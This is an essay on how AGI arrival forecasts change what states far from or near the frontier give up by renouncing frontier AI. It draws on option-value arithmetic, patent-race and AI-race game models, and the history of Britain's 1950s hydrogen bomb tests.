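# How AGI timelines change what latecomer states give up by renouncing frontier AI

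## What a state gives up when it renounces frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. As of late 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Some researchers want an international agreement to slow or cap that work, and any such agreement has to deal with states that do not build frontier systems but might one day try. One option is a bargain in which these states promise not to develop frontier AI in return for money, computing power, access to the leading states' systems or other benefits. The leading states' offer is called benefit-sharing.

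Some states give up more than others when they sign the same promise to renounce frontier AI. Take two imaginary countries at the end of 2026. Nearland has money, engineers, electricity and a supply of chips, and could build a system level with the best in two years if it committed itself. Farland would need twelve. Suppose both governments expect AI that can do the work of skilled people to arrive at the end of 2032. If both started now, Nearland would reach the frontier at the end of 2028, four years before that AI arrives, and Farland at the end of 2038, six years after. By signing, Nearland therefore gives up a real prospect of reaching the frontier in time, which Farland never had.

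Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. The arrival date is the date after which reaching the frontier no longer secures the advantage a state wanted from it. Catch-up time is how long a state would need, from a serious start, to field a system as good as the best ones, which keep improving in the meantime. The catch-up window is the period in which a state can still start and catch up in time. It closes at the arrival date minus the catch-up time, which is the end of 2030 for Nearland and the end of 2020 for Farland, so Farland has already missed it.

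Treating the arrival date as the date of AGI is an assumption, and the case for it rests on AI that does AI research. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that once the leading systems can match top experts at this research, the gap between leaders and followers will probably widen. This deadline does not apply to a state that only wants, for example, better hospital software.

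### Four things a state can lose

The example of Nearland and Farland measures the loss of the chance to be among the first to sell, which depends almost wholly on the window. Abecassis and colleagues, who want mid-sized states to build frontier systems together, expect a state that neither builds nor buys such systems to fall further and further behind the leaders in productivity, science and military operations. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), treats the contest as first-past-the-post between the United States and China, with all other states left to choose between forms of managed dependency. If that is right, most states have no chance of being first to sell, whenever AGI arrives.

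Income and skills are different, because a state gains them along the way. An attempt that misses the frontier still leaves behind data centres, datasets, engineers who know how to train large models and perhaps some researchers who came home for the project. Abecassis and colleagues make this point about their own proposal, which they say is not all-or-nothing. So Farland gives something up by its promise even if it lost its chance of reaching the frontier years ago.

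A state may give up less than it seems by renouncing frontier AI. Its data centres can still run other people's models, and a promise not to train frontier systems does not stop it from using AI well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* goes further and presents middle powers as free of a contest they were never going to win. Runners-up also seem to earn little. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. If other runners-up would earn similarly little, a government should be careful about counting frontier revenue among its losses.

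A state that could build frontier AI also has bargaining power, even if it never builds it. In an interview that Tom Reed posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, warns that once frontier AI is a core input to the economy, countries without it will remain customers, with little to withhold if the dominant power wants their land or a military base. Abecassis and colleagues add that a project need not lead the field to give its members weight in negotiations over AI rules. This bargaining power lasts only as long as other governments believe the state could build frontier AI. Nearland has some and would lose it by signing, perhaps permanently, because its engineers would not wait for the treaty to lapse. Farland has very little. Renouncing frontier AI leaves other sources of leverage intact. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading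 AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so Taiwan would keep that leverage even if it renounced frontier models.

Finally, a state that renounces frontier AI gives up its insurance against a foreign supplier cutting off access. Until this year that risk sounded theoretical. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) recounts what happened in June. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Washington later lifted both restrictions, but allied governments now have to plan for the possibility that it will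 impose them again.

How much a cut-off harms a state depends on what Winter-Levy and colleagues call the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, a state that loses access can switch to an open model with little loss. Abecassis and colleagues doubt that open models will remain a dependable fallback. Some open licences restrict use (Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications), and security agencies in the leading states may press developers to stop publishing models once those models become dangerous enough.

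Whether the promise takes away the insurance depends on how the treaty is drafted. A treaty that bars training at the frontier but permits a decent domestic model somewhat behind it leaves much of the insurance in place. If the treaty sets a low threshold, states lose the insurance as well as the chance to pursue frontier AI. That hurts Farland too, since a model well short of the frontier may be the only fallback it can build.

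### Who stands where in late 2026

Computing power is the easiest input to count. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips made there. All other countries combined have roughly 18 per cent. An older split that is still widely cited, 75 per cent American and 15 per cent Chinese, comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters. That count used a different method, so the difference between the two estimates is not evidence that China's share has fallen.

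Even the 18 per cent overstates the rest of the world's position. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American cloud companies also run data centres abroad, so a government may not be able to use the chips on its own soil. Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a country that added nothing for twelve months would see its share fall by more than two thirds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little redistribution by 2031, with China at around 15 per cent, Europe at 5 and all other countries outside the United States at 11.

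Training is even more concentrated. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, updated in August 2026.

The United States also leads in AI investment, though the size of its lead depends on what one counts. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford's index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. For AI infrastructure, Abecassis and colleagues cite expected 2025 spending of over $300 billion in the United States and nearly $100 billion in China, a ratio nearer 3 to 1. Infrastructure spending is probably the better guide to what each country can train. Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union's commitments to shared AI computing centres at over €20 billion, spread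 across several years.

Researchers are the one input where the world outside the United States and China looks strong, at least by one count. China and the United States lead a ranking by The Economist of where top AI researchers work, reproduced in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). But Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from other countries or work in them. This is a generous test, since it includes people who might be persuaded to come home, such as a Canadian at a laboratory in California. Still, researchers can relocate faster than power stations can be built, so a government that wants to shorten its catch-up time might reasonably start by recruiting them.

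States other than the two leaders now tend to be called middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) gives the term a testable definition: a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making still affects how others deploy AI. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are the boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release their own general-purpose models but fall below the threshold.

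The definition suits a study of regulation, because these states share the problem of governing models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. It is nearly useless as a guide to what a state would give up, because it groups all twenty jurisdictions together even though they differ widely. They include France, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, but also Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Schwab and colleagues scored them on economic weight, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other measures, with scores from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. Some are Nearlands and some are Farlands, so an agreement that offered them all the same package would offer some more than necessary or fail to persuade others.

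### When forecasters expect AGI

What a state gives up depends on AGI's arrival date as well as the state's distance from the frontier, and published forecasts of that date are more than twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project is a small group that models the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is its latest edition. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, is its last update on AGI. Metaculus is a public site that pools its users' predictions. On 26 July, its own list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. On 4 September, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's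 blog gave Metaculus's AGI date as February 2033.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
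| Metaculus, July and September 2026 | The "first general AI system", under the site's own criteria | October 2032, then February 2033 | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gives a median 80% |

The different definitions do not explain the spread in forecasts. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is, if anything, harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, yet the forecasters who used the harder test gave the earlier date. Timing explains a little of the spread, since the expert panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast in November. Most of the rest is disagreement about how AI progress works.

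The early forecasts also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August he gave even odds that the stronger milestone of AI researchers better than any human team would come before 2029. By November he and all his co-authors thought it likely in 2027. The main cause was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues admit that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors. They also report that three months earlier even their most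 aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration they now infer. A government could reasonably respond to such a large revision by taking the new date seriously or by waiting for the next update.

Since its August update, the AI Futures Project has explicitly assumed in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That assumption suits a state asking what it would miss if there were no agreement, but an effective agreement would delay AGI's arrival and so lengthen the window.

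The value of the same promise to renounce frontier AI changes with each forecast. If the November forecast is right, Nearland may well arrive a year late, and Farland far too late. On the Metaculus date, Nearland arrives about four years early and Farland nearly six years late. On the expert panel's median, even Farland, which takes until 2038, arrives about twelve years early and has something substantial to bargain with.

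No government knows which of these forecasts is right, and each has to name its terms before it finds out. Its price of renunciation, the least compensation that leaves it no worse off for giving up frontier development, therefore depends on when it believes AGI will arrive. Two governments with the same chips and engineers will ask for different sums if one believes Lifland and colleagues and the other believes the expert panel. A government can also give weight to more than one date. If a Farland minister thinks AGI will probably come in 2028 but allows a one-in-five chance that it takes until 2050, renouncing still means giving up a one-in-five chance of a successful project, and the minister will want compensation for that.

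## How distance and the arrival date set the price

To put a price on its signature, a government has to estimate what the chance it gives up is worth. Call the arrival date A, counted in years from today, and the catch-up time L. The prize V is everything the state would gain by reaching the frontier before A, compared with staying a customer of foreign suppliers. K is the cost of the programme. A state that tries pays K whatever happens and wins V only if AGI arrives after it has caught up, so on average an attempt is worth

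P(A > L) × V − K

where P(A > L) is the probability that AGI takes longer to arrive than the state takes to catch up. If the result is negative, a sensible government does not start, and it loses nothing. The option to try is therefore worth whichever is larger, zero or P(A > L) × V − K. That option is the core of the price of renunciation.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and undiscounted, so a gain in twelve years counts as much as a gain today. Nearland is two years from the frontier and would pay 20 for its programme. Farland is twelve years from the frontier and would pay 40, because it has more to build. The prize is 100 for both.

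For the arrival date, assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived before. If m is the median number of years to arrival, then

P(A > L) = 2<sup>−L/m</sup>

so the chance of being in time halves with every m years that the state needs. Short timelines here mean a median of 3 years and long timelines a median of 24, which from the end of 2026 puts AGI in 2050, the expert panel's median.

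| State and timelines | Chance of catching up in time | Prize times chance, minus cost | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearland, short | 63% | 63 − 20 | 43 |
| Nearland, long | 94% | 94 − 20 | 74 |
| Farland, short | 6% | 6 − 40 | 0 |
| Farland, long | 71% | 71 − 40 | 31 |

Farland's option has value only if the median arrival date is more than about nine years away, while Nearland's has value if it is more than about ten months away. With a median of six years, close to the Metaculus date, Nearland would give up 59 by signing and Farland would give up nothing.

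The table leaves out two of the losses described earlier. If I stands for the income and skills gained along the way and B for the lost bargaining power, the price becomes

the larger of zero and [P(A > L) × V + I − K], plus B

Suppose I is 10. Nearland's price rises to 53 under short timelines and 84 under long ones. Farland's price rises to 41 under long timelines but stays at zero under short ones, because a programme that would lose 34 would still lose 24 with the extra 10. Farland might still run a smaller programme that doesn't aim at the frontier, say one that costs 10 and returns 15. It would lose that gain of 5 points only if the treaty's threshold were low enough to ban the smaller programme.

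B sits outside the brackets because a state can use the threat of a programme without starting one. But other governments can make the same calculation, and they have little reason to fear a programme that would leave its owner 34 points worse off, so B is probably small wherever the option is worth zero. The rest of the example sets I and B to zero.

### The price of delay and the price of giving up

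Suppose Nearland starts a year late, so that it reaches the frontier three years from now. Under short timelines, its chance of being in time falls from 63 to 50 per cent, and the value of its option falls by 13 points, from 43 to 30. Under long timelines, the same delay lowers the value by less than 3 points out of 74. "Now or never" fairly describes the first case, as long as it refers to what Nearland loses by waiting. Permanent renunciation still gives up less under short timelines, 43 points against 74, because there is already a 37 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before Nearland reaches the frontier, even if it starts today.

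The 13-point loss applies if Nearland commits now to spending the money next year, whatever happens in between. If it can cancel the spending when AGI has already arrived by then, it loses about 9 points from the year's delay under short timelines and 2 under long ones. With that option to cancel, Nearland loses 29 points from a five-year promise under short timelines, about two thirds of the 43 it would lose from a permanent one. Under long timelines it loses 10 rather than 74. So limiting a treaty to five years, instead of making it permanent, is a large concession to a government with long timelines and a modest one to a government with short timelines.

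A constant yearly chance of AGI is a crude assumption. If Nearland's government were certain that AGI would arrive in exactly three years, it could wait a year and lose nothing, but if it waited one more day it would lose the full 80 points. Real beliefs fall somewhere between a constant chance and certainty, with some years likelier than others, and a government loses the most by delaying just before the likelier years.

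Discounting matters more than any of this. At 5 per cent a year, with the programme's cost paid at the start, the answer depends on when the prize pays out. If the prize is income from selling frontier AI, it begins once the state has something to sell. Nearland's option is then worth 37 points under short timelines and 66 under long ones, so it is still worth more under long timelines. A year's delay still loses Nearland 13 points under short timelines, but the loss under long timelines doubles to about 5. Farland's prize is twelve years off, and the 31 points its option was worth under long timelines fall to zero, or to about 10 if it can spread the cost evenly over the twelve years.

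Suppose instead that the prize is a military or strategic advantage that a state can use only once AGI exists. Under long timelines the state may wait decades to use it, and Nearland's option falls to 12, compared with 27 under short timelines. Farland's falls to zero in both cases. So a state gives up more by renouncing frontier AI under long timelines if it mainly wants income, but not if it mainly wants to be among the powers that have AGI when it arrives. Governments that want both will be somewhere in between, and it is hard to know where without knowing how they weigh security against revenue.

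### What it is worth to wait and see

The table gives Farland nothing under short timelines, but a distant government can conclude that it loses almost nothing by signing only if it is nearly certain that AGI will arrive soon.

Suppose Farland's government gives long timelines a 30 per cent chance and short ones 70 per cent. If it had to decide today, it would estimate a 26 per cent chance of catching up in time (71 per cent if timelines are long and 6 per cent if they are short, weighted by its beliefs). That is too low to justify spending 40, so it would not start. But it can wait until it becomes clear which case it is in, and start only if timelines are long. This gives it a 30 per cent chance of an option worth 31, or about 9 points. A permanent promise to renounce frontier AI would give up those points, even though Farland has no programme and no plan for one.

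Farland's loss falls below 1 point only if its government gives long timelines a probability of about 3 per cent or less. Few people who have followed the forecasts could honestly be that sure. The AI Futures Project, which now expects AGI earlier than almost anyone, changed its view substantially in three months.

The 9 points depend on Farland learning the truth quickly and cheaply. If the truth takes three years to emerge, about 8 points are left, since Farland loses little by waiting if AGI is decades away. Discounting has a larger effect. At 5 per cent a year, the option's value falls to about 3 points if Farland can spread its costs, and to zero if it has to pay them at the start. "Almost nothing" can therefore be right, but the reason is that the benefit is distant, and a patient government could reasonably disagree.

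Waiting has no such value for Nearland. It would start its programme whether timelines are short or long, so learning which is true would not change its decision, and each year of waiting reduces its chances. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to keep their options open and gather information where the right choice is unclear, which suits Farland. But they also warn that a country that waits for complete clarity may be too late to benefit, and this warning applies to Nearland. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s and China's in electric-vehicle infrastructure in the 2010s, both of which would have been worth less if the governments had waited.

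### Does a state just behind the frontier race or give up?

So far the example has assumed that the leaders keep the same pace whatever others do. If they speed up when a rival gets close, the rival takes longer to catch up and its option loses value. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s as a patent race, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward.

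In the best-known model of such a race, a firm that starts slightly later than its rival drops out at once, however small the gap and even though it could still have made the discovery first. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of a discovery rises with the time they have spent on research. It assumes that research is profitable for one firm alone but not for two firms that both carry on to the end. The leader will always be the first to reach the point where carrying on is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it will not leave. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit at that point, so it quits immediately to save money.

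This changes if the follower can leapfrog, by which they mean moving ahead in accumulated progress and becoming the favourite. They give two ways this could happen. Research may pass through stages, so that a lucky follower can complete the first stage before the leader does. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

In their model of the second case, a firm can take one step towards the discovery in each period, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both sprint. A firm one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes quits, and on average it earns nothing. A firm two steps behind always quits, because even after paying for a sprint it would still be at least one step behind, where it could expect to earn nothing. Raising the prize makes level firms compete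 for longer but does not keep a firm that is two steps behind in the race. In the price formula, by contrast, a larger V always raises the value of an option that already has some value.

Fudenberg and colleagues also consider a prize that loses its value at a known date because a substitute arrives. The follower, if it competes at all, then drops out after a certain time. This is the same catch-up window, except that the leader's presence helps to close it.

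Later work mostly agrees that effort is concentrated among close rivals. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. So a state that starts further back can still win if it is more patient or values the prize more. Harris and Vickers (1987) added technological uncertainty in *Racing with Uncertainty* and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. People behave roughly this way in the laboratory too. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired participants at random, varied their starting positions and found that tied players made the most effort on average.

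A follower may also do something rash before it gives up. In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) lets each side choose between steady progress and a gamble that may move it forwards or back. The follower drops out once the lead is large, but before that it gambles, however poor the odds. In AI, a government in that position might stake its whole programme on an unproven method or cut back on safety testing. A treaty that kept such a state out of frontier AI would do a lot of good, so the leaders have a reason to pay it more than the minimum it would accept.

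Nearland is two years behind, which may be closer to two steps than to none. If the leaders can see its programme and respond, the patent-race results suggest that it would quit and that its option is worth well under 43. But those results hold only if the prize is too small to support two competitors. That is doubtful for AI income, since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell frontier systems, but more plausible for a decisive military advantage. The results also describe firms that want profit, whereas a government may fund a programme it expects to lose money on as insurance against being cut off. The figure of 43 is therefore best treated as a ceiling for the part of the prize that only one winner can hold, and as a fair estimate for the part that several can share.

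### Models of a race between two leaders

Two recent models do predict racing, but their players are rivals at the front of the field.

The simpler one comes from the American research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two identical countries, such as the United States and China, each choosing between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a larger payoff than the other. If either goes faster, both bear a shared cost that represents misuse, loss of control or war. Let g be the gap between first and second place, c the shared cost, and x the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first when its rival accelerates, which is below one half. Each country then accelerates whatever the other does if

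(0.5 − x) × g > c

and both end up worse off than if neither had. To take invented numbers, if g is 60 and x is 0.3, the left side is 12, and the countries race whenever they put the shared cost below 12. Above 12, staying at the normal pace becomes stable as well, provided each trusts the other to do it.

Beliefs about timelines enter when the countries make this choice round after round. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both collect an interim return from ordinary AI progress. Let d be how much more a country earns in such a round by staying at the normal pace than by accelerating, while its rival stays at the normal pace. If each country fixes its choice until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

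((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × g − c) < d

If a round lasts a year, the first factor is about 0.26 when the median time to AGI is 3 years and about 0.03 when it is 24 years, so the temptation to get ahead counts nearly nine times as much under the shorter timeline. With g and x unchanged and a shared cost of 5, restraint has to yield 1.8 points a year more than acceleration under the shorter timeline, but only 0.2 more under the longer one.

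Long timelines therefore make restraint easier in RAND's model, while in the price formula they can increase what a state gives up by renouncing. The results differ because RAND's two leaders slow down together and keep their places, whereas a latecomer that renounces gives up its place for good. The RAND result also holds only if restraint earns more than rushing in the interim. If rushing earns more, d is negative and long timelines do not help. Abraham and colleagues list several other factors they left out, including unequal countries, more than two players and advantages of coming second.

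*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows for unequal countries. In its model, two superpowers decide once whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant fields) or to pause. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, but if it races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each country's choice depends on the gap between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is and how bad the country thinks a loss of control would be.

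Four outcomes are possible. If the leader and the laggard both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. At intermediate levels of fear, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If the leader is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races to take advantage, an outcome called subversion. If neither is afraid enough, both race. This outcome, called preemption, dominates when the two are nearly level.

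Their formulas show how bad a country must think losing control would be before it will pause. When the winner gets everything and the technology is fairly predictable, two equally advanced countries will keep to a mutual pause only if each thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the winner's advantage is 30 per cent smaller, 0.8 times is enough. To pause while the other races, a country would have to think losing control nearly nine times as bad as a safe win would be good.

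The laggard's threshold for a mutual pause rises towards 4.2 as the gap widens, so in the model a distant country is harder to restrain than a close one. This result arises because the model counts the added risk of racing but not the expense of a programme. If a laggard has a 5 per cent chance of winning when both pause, racing against a paused leader lifts that chance to 19 per cent. On a prize of 100, the gain is worth about 14 points, even if the laggard ignores the danger. Nearland's programme costs 20 and Farland's 40, so neither would race.

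Both models leave out states like Nearland, so neither directly shows what such a state would do. Roussel and colleagues justify having only two players by the concentration of computing power and talent in two countries. The models do support a narrower claim, that states that are almost level have strong reasons to race. A government two years behind may not be in that position, even if it values its chance highly.

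### A treaty that freezes the frontier

Besides delaying AGI, a treaty that stops the leading states' programmes also stops the target that latecomers are chasing.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much this matters in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, a follower's systems are as good as the leader's were six months earlier. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means absorbing knowledge developed at the frontier. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

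If the leader halts, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy and depends more on its own slow research. A follower with more computing power and less need to copy catches up sooner. With as much computing power as the leader, it would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

If both sides agree to pause but keep buying chips, a follower that later breaks the agreement can catch up faster. In Gan's calibration, computing power doubles every six months with or without a pause. A follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. The visible gap is the same after two years, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, which uses invented national payoffs,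 the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months.

The six- and twelve-month figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan models two rival powers, so applying the model to a state further back is an inference, but the same mechanism applies. A state that adds chips while the frontier is frozen gets closer to it each year, even if it uses the chips to run other people's models. In the price formula, the freeze pushes A back and reduces L.

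A treaty that freezes the frontier can give a state that was too far behind a chance to catch up. Suppose that, under short timelines, the leaders freeze the frontier for six years, and that Farland could reach a stationary frontier in six years instead of twelve. If Farland stays outside the treaty, it catches up just as the freeze ends. Its option, which was worth nothing before the treaty, is now worth up to 60, the prize of 100 minus the cost of 40. Nearland's option rises from 43 to as much as 80.

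What Farland can ask for in return for signing depends on what would happen if it refused. If the treaty would collapse, Farland would be back in the old race, in which it had no chance, so it should settle for very little. If the leaders would freeze their programmes anyway, Farland could catch up while they stood still, so it can ask for up to 60. The leaders therefore have a reason to get distant states to sign before a freeze starts. They also have a reason to limit the growth of computing power during the freeze, since catch-up times shrink much less if nobody can add chips.

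Reaching a frozen frontier is worth less than these figures suggest if the leaders can pull away again afterwards. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, less than four months after it restarts on schedule. Copying the leader was the follower's main source of progress, and once it is ahead it has only its own research, which runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Similarly, a latecomer might sell systems as good as anyone's for a few years, but the leaders would probably still reach AGI first, so Farland's 60 is realistic only if most of the prize is income.

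### Speed and the frontier premium

The analysis above varies the speed of progress but holds the prize, V, at 100. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that middle powers should plan around both the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium. The premium should be counted in V, because reaching the frontier adds little if a state can already get open or cheap systems that are nearly as good as the best ones.

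They combine fast or slow progress with a large or small premium to get four scenarios: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. The table below illustrates how the price would change between such scenarios. It uses the worked example's short timelines for fast progress and its long timelines for slow progress, keeps the same costs, and cuts the prize from 100 to 30 where the premium is small.

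| | Large premium (V = 100) | Small premium (V = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Nearland 43, Farland 0 | Nearland 0, Farland 0 |
| Slow progress | Nearland 74, Farland 31 | Nearland 8, Farland 0 |

Farland's price is above zero in only one of the four cases. Nearland's price varies more with the premium than with the speed of progress, so the size of the premium matters more to a Nearland minister than AGI forecasts do.

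Distance and the arrival date also tend to move together. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that if progress comes from ever more computing power, it may be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. In their Chokepoint World, which combines the two, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because laboratories have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, the gap between American and Chinese systems widens, and Washington has the means and the motive to ration access. They see the June restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 as an early sign of such a regime.

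In that world Farland would suffer badly if it were cut off, but it still gives up nothing by renouncing frontier AI, because it could not have built a substitute in time even if it had not signed. For some middle powers, Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off, and Farland could still look for one after signing.

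## Britain's hydrogen bomb and the nuclear cut-off date

States that were behind in developing nuclear weapons twice faced a deadline for catching up. In the 1950s Britain hurried to finish a hydrogen bomb before a ban on nuclear tests could stop it. A decade later, the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised only states that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and required every other member to promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

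### Britain's race against a test ban

Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and was hundreds of times as powerful. On 27 July 1954 the British cabinet decided to build one too. According to *Questions on the British H-Bomb* (Norris, 1992), Winston Churchill had told his colleagues that Britain could not expect to keep its influence as a world power without the most up-to-date nuclear weapons.

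Pressure for a test ban was already growing. In March 1954, fallout from an American test had reached 236 Marshall Islanders and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A ban would have kept Britain behind the United States and the Soviet Union. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* explains that Britain had to finish the tests it needed before the two superpowers agreed to stop, because no British government could have carried on alone after that.

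Nobody knew when a test ban would come, so William Penney, who ran the weapons programme, wanted what he called a fall-back, a very large fission bomb that would use a lot of expensive material but would probably work first time. The historian Lorna Arnold, quoted by Norris, wrote that Penney's staff were under pressure "to beat the ban on testing".

Ministers were more guarded in public. On 11 March 1957, two months before the first test, the government told the House of Commons that it was willing to discuss limiting tests but that a ban was "quite a different problem", according to Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament. Two weeks later the MP Arthur Henderson asked whether Britain would stop after one explosion while disarmament talks continued. R. A. Butler, answering for the prime minister, had nothing to add to an earlier statement. Henderson then asked why one hydrogen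 bomb would not give the government the parity it wanted (Hansard, 1957).

One explosion turned out not to be enough. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1957 | About 300 kilotons | Far below the design |
| 31 May 1957 | 720–800 kilotons | The fall-back fission bomb, which the government presented as a hydrogen bomb |
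| 19 June 1957 | About 200 kilotons | Worse than the first test |
| 8 November 1957 | 1.8 megatons | The first real British hydrogen bomb, at nearly twice the predicted yield |
| 28 April 1958 | About 3 megatons | Still the largest British test |
| 22 August to 23 September 1958 | Four smaller tests | Lighter designs that were harder to disable |

After the June failure, Penney's deputy William Cook said the team must repeat the work, if it could, "before the ban comes into force", as Norris records. The Foreign Office warned that a moratorium might begin in late October. To save time and money, the organisers moved the November test from the waters off remote Malden Island to within about 37 kilometres of the airfield on Christmas Island, where 3,000 men were based. The explosion damaged buildings and fuel tanks. According to *Grappling with the Bomb* (Maclellan, 2017), the authorities at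 first took the island's Gilbertese workers and their families offshore during tests or housed them aboard naval vessels, but dropped these precautions for the final tests of 1958. Moving the test closer to the base fits the prediction from patent-race models that a follower running out of time will take risks it would otherwise avoid.

Before Britain's April 1958 test, the Soviet Union had announced that it was suspending its own tests. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, asked whether Britain needed to go on testing before a planned summit. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, answered that some of Gaitskell's party wanted Britain to keep the bomb to bargain with, so it was "just as well we should have had this last test". Gaitskell replied that the argument was irrelevant because Britain already had the bomb (Hansard, 1958).

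On 22 August President Eisenhower announced a moratorium on nuclear testing, to begin on 31 October. Britain started its last test series the same day, and by the end of September it had enough data to accept a one-year halt.

The cabinet's decision and the first successful test were about 39 months apart. At that pace, Britain could have started as late as July 1955 and still tested before the 1958 moratorium, so it had roughly a year to spare, though ministers could not know that. If the moratorium had started in late October 1957, as the Foreign Office feared, Britain would have missed it by days. The deadline was also less final than it looked, since the nuclear powers resumed testing in 1961 and 1962. A state that gives up because it expects to miss a deadline can be wrong about when the deadline will come or whether it will last.

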